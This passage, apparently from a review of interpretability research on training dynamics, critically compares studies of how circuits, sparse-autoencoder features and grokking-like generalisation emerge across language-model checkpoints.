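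Adding up a behaviour over all the heads in the circuit avoids this error but can still mislead. In the Pythia circuits, the total successor behaviour eventually declined while performance on the related task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have had a larger effect. A safer way to measure what the model depends on is to define the step first, find the heads that perform it at each checkpoint, and ablate them together.

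They think self-repair may explain why performance stayed level, but they did not test this. Researchers can't tell from released checkpoints whether one head faded because another had taken over, or the other took over because the first had faded. To find out, they would have to suppress one of the heads during training.

The spacing of the checkpoints also limits how precisely anyone can date the early changes. After step 512, Pythia's developers saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, and each step used 2.1 million tokens. Only one checkpoint, at 4.2 billion tokens, falls in the window when Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. At that resolution, the timing seems fairly repeatable. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that previous-token heads emerged at similar checkpoints in every random seed of a 14-million-parameter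 Pythia model.

### Following features across checkpoints

Another way to handle changing heads is to track what the model represents. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each stands for one recognisable concept. Training a separate autoencoder on every checkpoint gives lists that are hard to compare. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models' output weights develop, points out that autoencoders trained from different seeds learn partly different features, so matching features between lists is error-prone.

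A crosscoder learns one list for several checkpoints together. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used the form

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^c_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^c_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x_c$ is the activation at checkpoint $c$ and $\hat x_c$ is its reconstruction. The strengths $f$ are common to all the checkpoints, but each feature has its own direction at each one. If the direction for feature 7 has a length near 0 at one checkpoint and 2 at the next, the feature emerged in between, and it is still feature 7.

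A model can contain a feature without using it, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much deleting each feature would change the model's preference for the right word on tests of grammatical agreement. They divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over all checkpoints. For example, effects of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 at three checkpoints become shares of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

They applied the method to three open models with about a billion parameters each, using a list of 16,384 features for the middle layer. Pythia-1B's accuracy on agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion, then stayed level. These are some of the features they found:

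| Feature responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Grammatical detectors tended to replace detectors for particular word fragments, and this continued long after accuracy had levelled off. In the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, features for single languages tended to merge into shared ones, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

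The shares use absolute values, so a feature that harms the right answer counts the same as one that helps. They are also relative, so a feature with a share of 0.99 can still have a small effect. Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects of deletions from gradients, which they acknowledge does not strictly guarantee a causal relationship, and they labelled the features by hand.

With three checkpoints, the method can only place the preposition feature's appearance between 4 and 286 billion training tokens. It also doesn't identify the heads or neurons that write the feature into the middle layer. *Learning to Read Out* narrows the gaps in time by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints. Its rule for when a feature is active includes the length of the feature's vector, so a feature can appear or fade while keeping the same position in the dictionary.

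### Splitting the loss

Crosscoders still require someone to choose the checkpoints and the task. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for abrupt changes without naming an ability in advance. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in loss by training direction as well as by example. Apart from a correction for curvature, the part of the change on example $x$ that comes from movement along direction $b$ is

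$$\langle b, \nabla L(x)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle,$$

the slope of the loss in that direction multiplied by how far the weights moved along it. With slopes of −2 and 1 in two directions and movements of 0.10 and 0.15, the contributions are −0.20 and +0.15. The loss on the example falls by only 0.05, which hides a much larger improvement in one direction.

POLCA splits the change in each example's loss among directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various points in training, then clusters examples whose loss changed in similar ways along those directions. In a test on three-digit addition with a 9-million-parameter model, clustering ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the sums that involved carrying a 1, which made up at most 51 per cent of any cluster. With POLCA, these sums made up 97 per cent of the best cluster. About 36 per cent of POLCA's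 clusters also had a breakthrough after the ordinary loss had levelled off, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves.

They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. For example, one cluster consisted of places where the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

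The addition result is good evidence that average loss hides real changes, because the researchers knew which sums needed a carry. The Wikipedia result is weaker evidence because they labelled the clusters after finding them. They also discarded examples where a direction's contribution had increased the loss, which makes shared improvements easier to find. A direction combines weight changes from across the model, so it shows when a change happened and which examples benefited, but it does not isolate a circuit.

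Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded the loss every 20 steps on the addition task. Pythia's later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and many short changes would begin and end between them.

### Does grokking occur in pretraining?

Language models usually train on most of their text about once, so there is no obvious point when they fit a training set but fail on a test set. Claims of grokking during pretraining depend on what researchers use instead of this comparison between training and test performance.

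In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) examined ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. At each layer, a router sends the input to a few of many subnetworks called experts. For each of four subjects, including mathematics and code, they took 10,000 training texts and 10,000 test questions. They counted a text as memorised once its loss had become low and stable. Before testing a checkpoint, they briefly fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

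They grouped texts by when the model memorised them and questions by when it began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they plotted, accuracy rose after the loss had levelled off, which they call local grokking. But sorting questions by when the model starts to get them right makes a jump in each group's accuracy almost inevitable. Low loss is also a doubtful sign of memorisation in single-pass training because, as they note, the model may reach it on texts it has not yet seen.

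One progress measure compares the lists of experts that different texts pass through by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into another. This distance started low, rose as the model learned individual texts, and fell after memorisation. Its correlation with test accuracy was between −0.93 and −0.98 in the four subjects.

The correlations are less impressive than they look. They cover only the checkpoints after accuracy began its sustained rise, out of ten at most, and the rank correlations suggest even fewer. For mathematics, all five reported values could come from four checkpoints with one tie. The highest possible value would then be 0.949, and any quantity that moved steadily in one direction would reach it. A second measure describes how smoothly one text's route runs from layer to layer. Higher values in its formula mean less consistency, yet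 Li and colleagues interpret its positive correlation with accuracy as a sign of greater consistency.

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that this work has no validation split and that the fine-tuning may have contributed to the results. They trained their own models, with 35, 60 and 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A pair of sentences counted as exposed if the phrase that decides its grammaticality appeared word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

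The delay was the number of steps between reaching 80 per cent accuracy on the exposed pairs and reaching 80 per cent on the unexposed ones. To check that the sizes of the two groups did not cause the delay, the researchers split the same pairs at random 1,000 times. In the model with 60 million parameters, the real delay was significantly longer than the delays from the random splits for five of six grammatical phenomena in at least two of three seeds. The sixth had no delay, so they left it out of the main analysis.

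This is a better test, but it doesn't show that the model fitted seen phrases first and generalised later. The words in phrases that occur in a corpus are probably more common, which could make those phrases easier, and random splits don't control for that. A pair also counted as exposed if its phrase appeared at any time in the 2,000 steps, so the model could pass 80 per cent before it had seen all the exposed phrases.

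The internal changes also differed from those in modular addition, where the embedding's effective rank falls. Muckatira and colleagues found that the rank of the differences between the model's representations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences was higher after generalisation. The two results describe different matrices, so they don't conflict, but a falling rank is not a general sign of grokking. Muckatira and colleagues also found that attention to the relevant earlier word was concentrated in a few heads. Those heads are candidates for the mechanism, but confirming their role would require an ablation or an altered training run.

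### The same path with and without grokking

A controlled experiment in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) casts doubt on how much delayed generalisation reveals about the mechanism. The researchers trained transformers on invented facts that the models had to combine in pairs. For instance, a model given "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should work out when Barack's wife was born. Michelle is the bridge between the two facts.

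There were 40,000 facts. The models saw all of them singly, but in the basic version 2,000 never appeared in a combined training question. The test used those facts in combinations. As a progress measure, the researchers decoded the activations in the middle layers with the model's own output weights and checked whether the bridge appeared. They then changed the training data:

| Combined training questions with the 2,000 facts | Course of training | Bridge in the middle layers? |
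|---|---|---|
| None | Fits training data by 100,000 steps, answers test questions reliably after 1 million | Yes, consistently from about 300,000 steps |
| Each fact in both positions | Every correct test answer goes through the bridge within 300,000 steps | Yes |
| Each fact in the second position only | Delayed generalisation, as in grokking | No |

The first two models reached their answers in the same way, although only the first had grokked. He and colleagues conclude that grokking did not create a new way of reasoning. In their account, the path forms early for facts the model has practised combining, and the long delay is the time the model takes to bring the remaining facts into that path.

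The third model showed the behaviour of grokking without having the expected circuit, a case the researchers call fake grokking. They tested the difference by teaching the models 2,000 new facts. The models with the circuit could often use a new fact as the first step of a combination, but failed when it was the second step. The fake-grokked model memorised the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all.

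He and colleagues changed the training data, so their result is stronger evidence than a comparison of curves. But "the same path" still means only that the bridge appeared in both models, which could have used different components to produce it. Decoding can also miss a bridge that the model stores in a form its output weights can't read. The networks reused the same weights at every layer, unlike ordinary language models, and He and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to standard transformers.

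### Altered runs and missing checkpoints

Few of these studies altered training to test their explanation, and the two that did used small models or invented facts.

| Study | Dates a change? | Detects a mechanism? | Identifies the part responsible? | Altered training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | A type of head, in small models | Yes, the architecture |
| Tigges and colleagues | To the nearest checkpoint | Yes, by ablation | Heads in use at each checkpoint, not what made them form | No |
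| Bayazit and colleagues | Between widely spaced checkpoints | Features, by estimated ablation | No | No |
| Kangaslahti and colleagues | Yes | Not directly | No | No |
| Li and colleagues | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Muckatira and colleagues | To the nearest 100 steps | Not directly | Candidate heads only | No |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by decoding | No | Yes, the data |

One reason is the cost of retraining, and another is that researchers depend on what developers release. Tigges and colleagues left out OLMo, another open family, because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time, so their findings come from Pythia alone. Bayazit and colleagues could sample the original training data for Pythia and OLMo, but for BLOOM they used a different public collection of web text, mixed to match the languages in BLOOM's data. Developers of the leading commercial models generally publish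 neither checkpoints nor training data, so outside researchers can't apply these methods to them.
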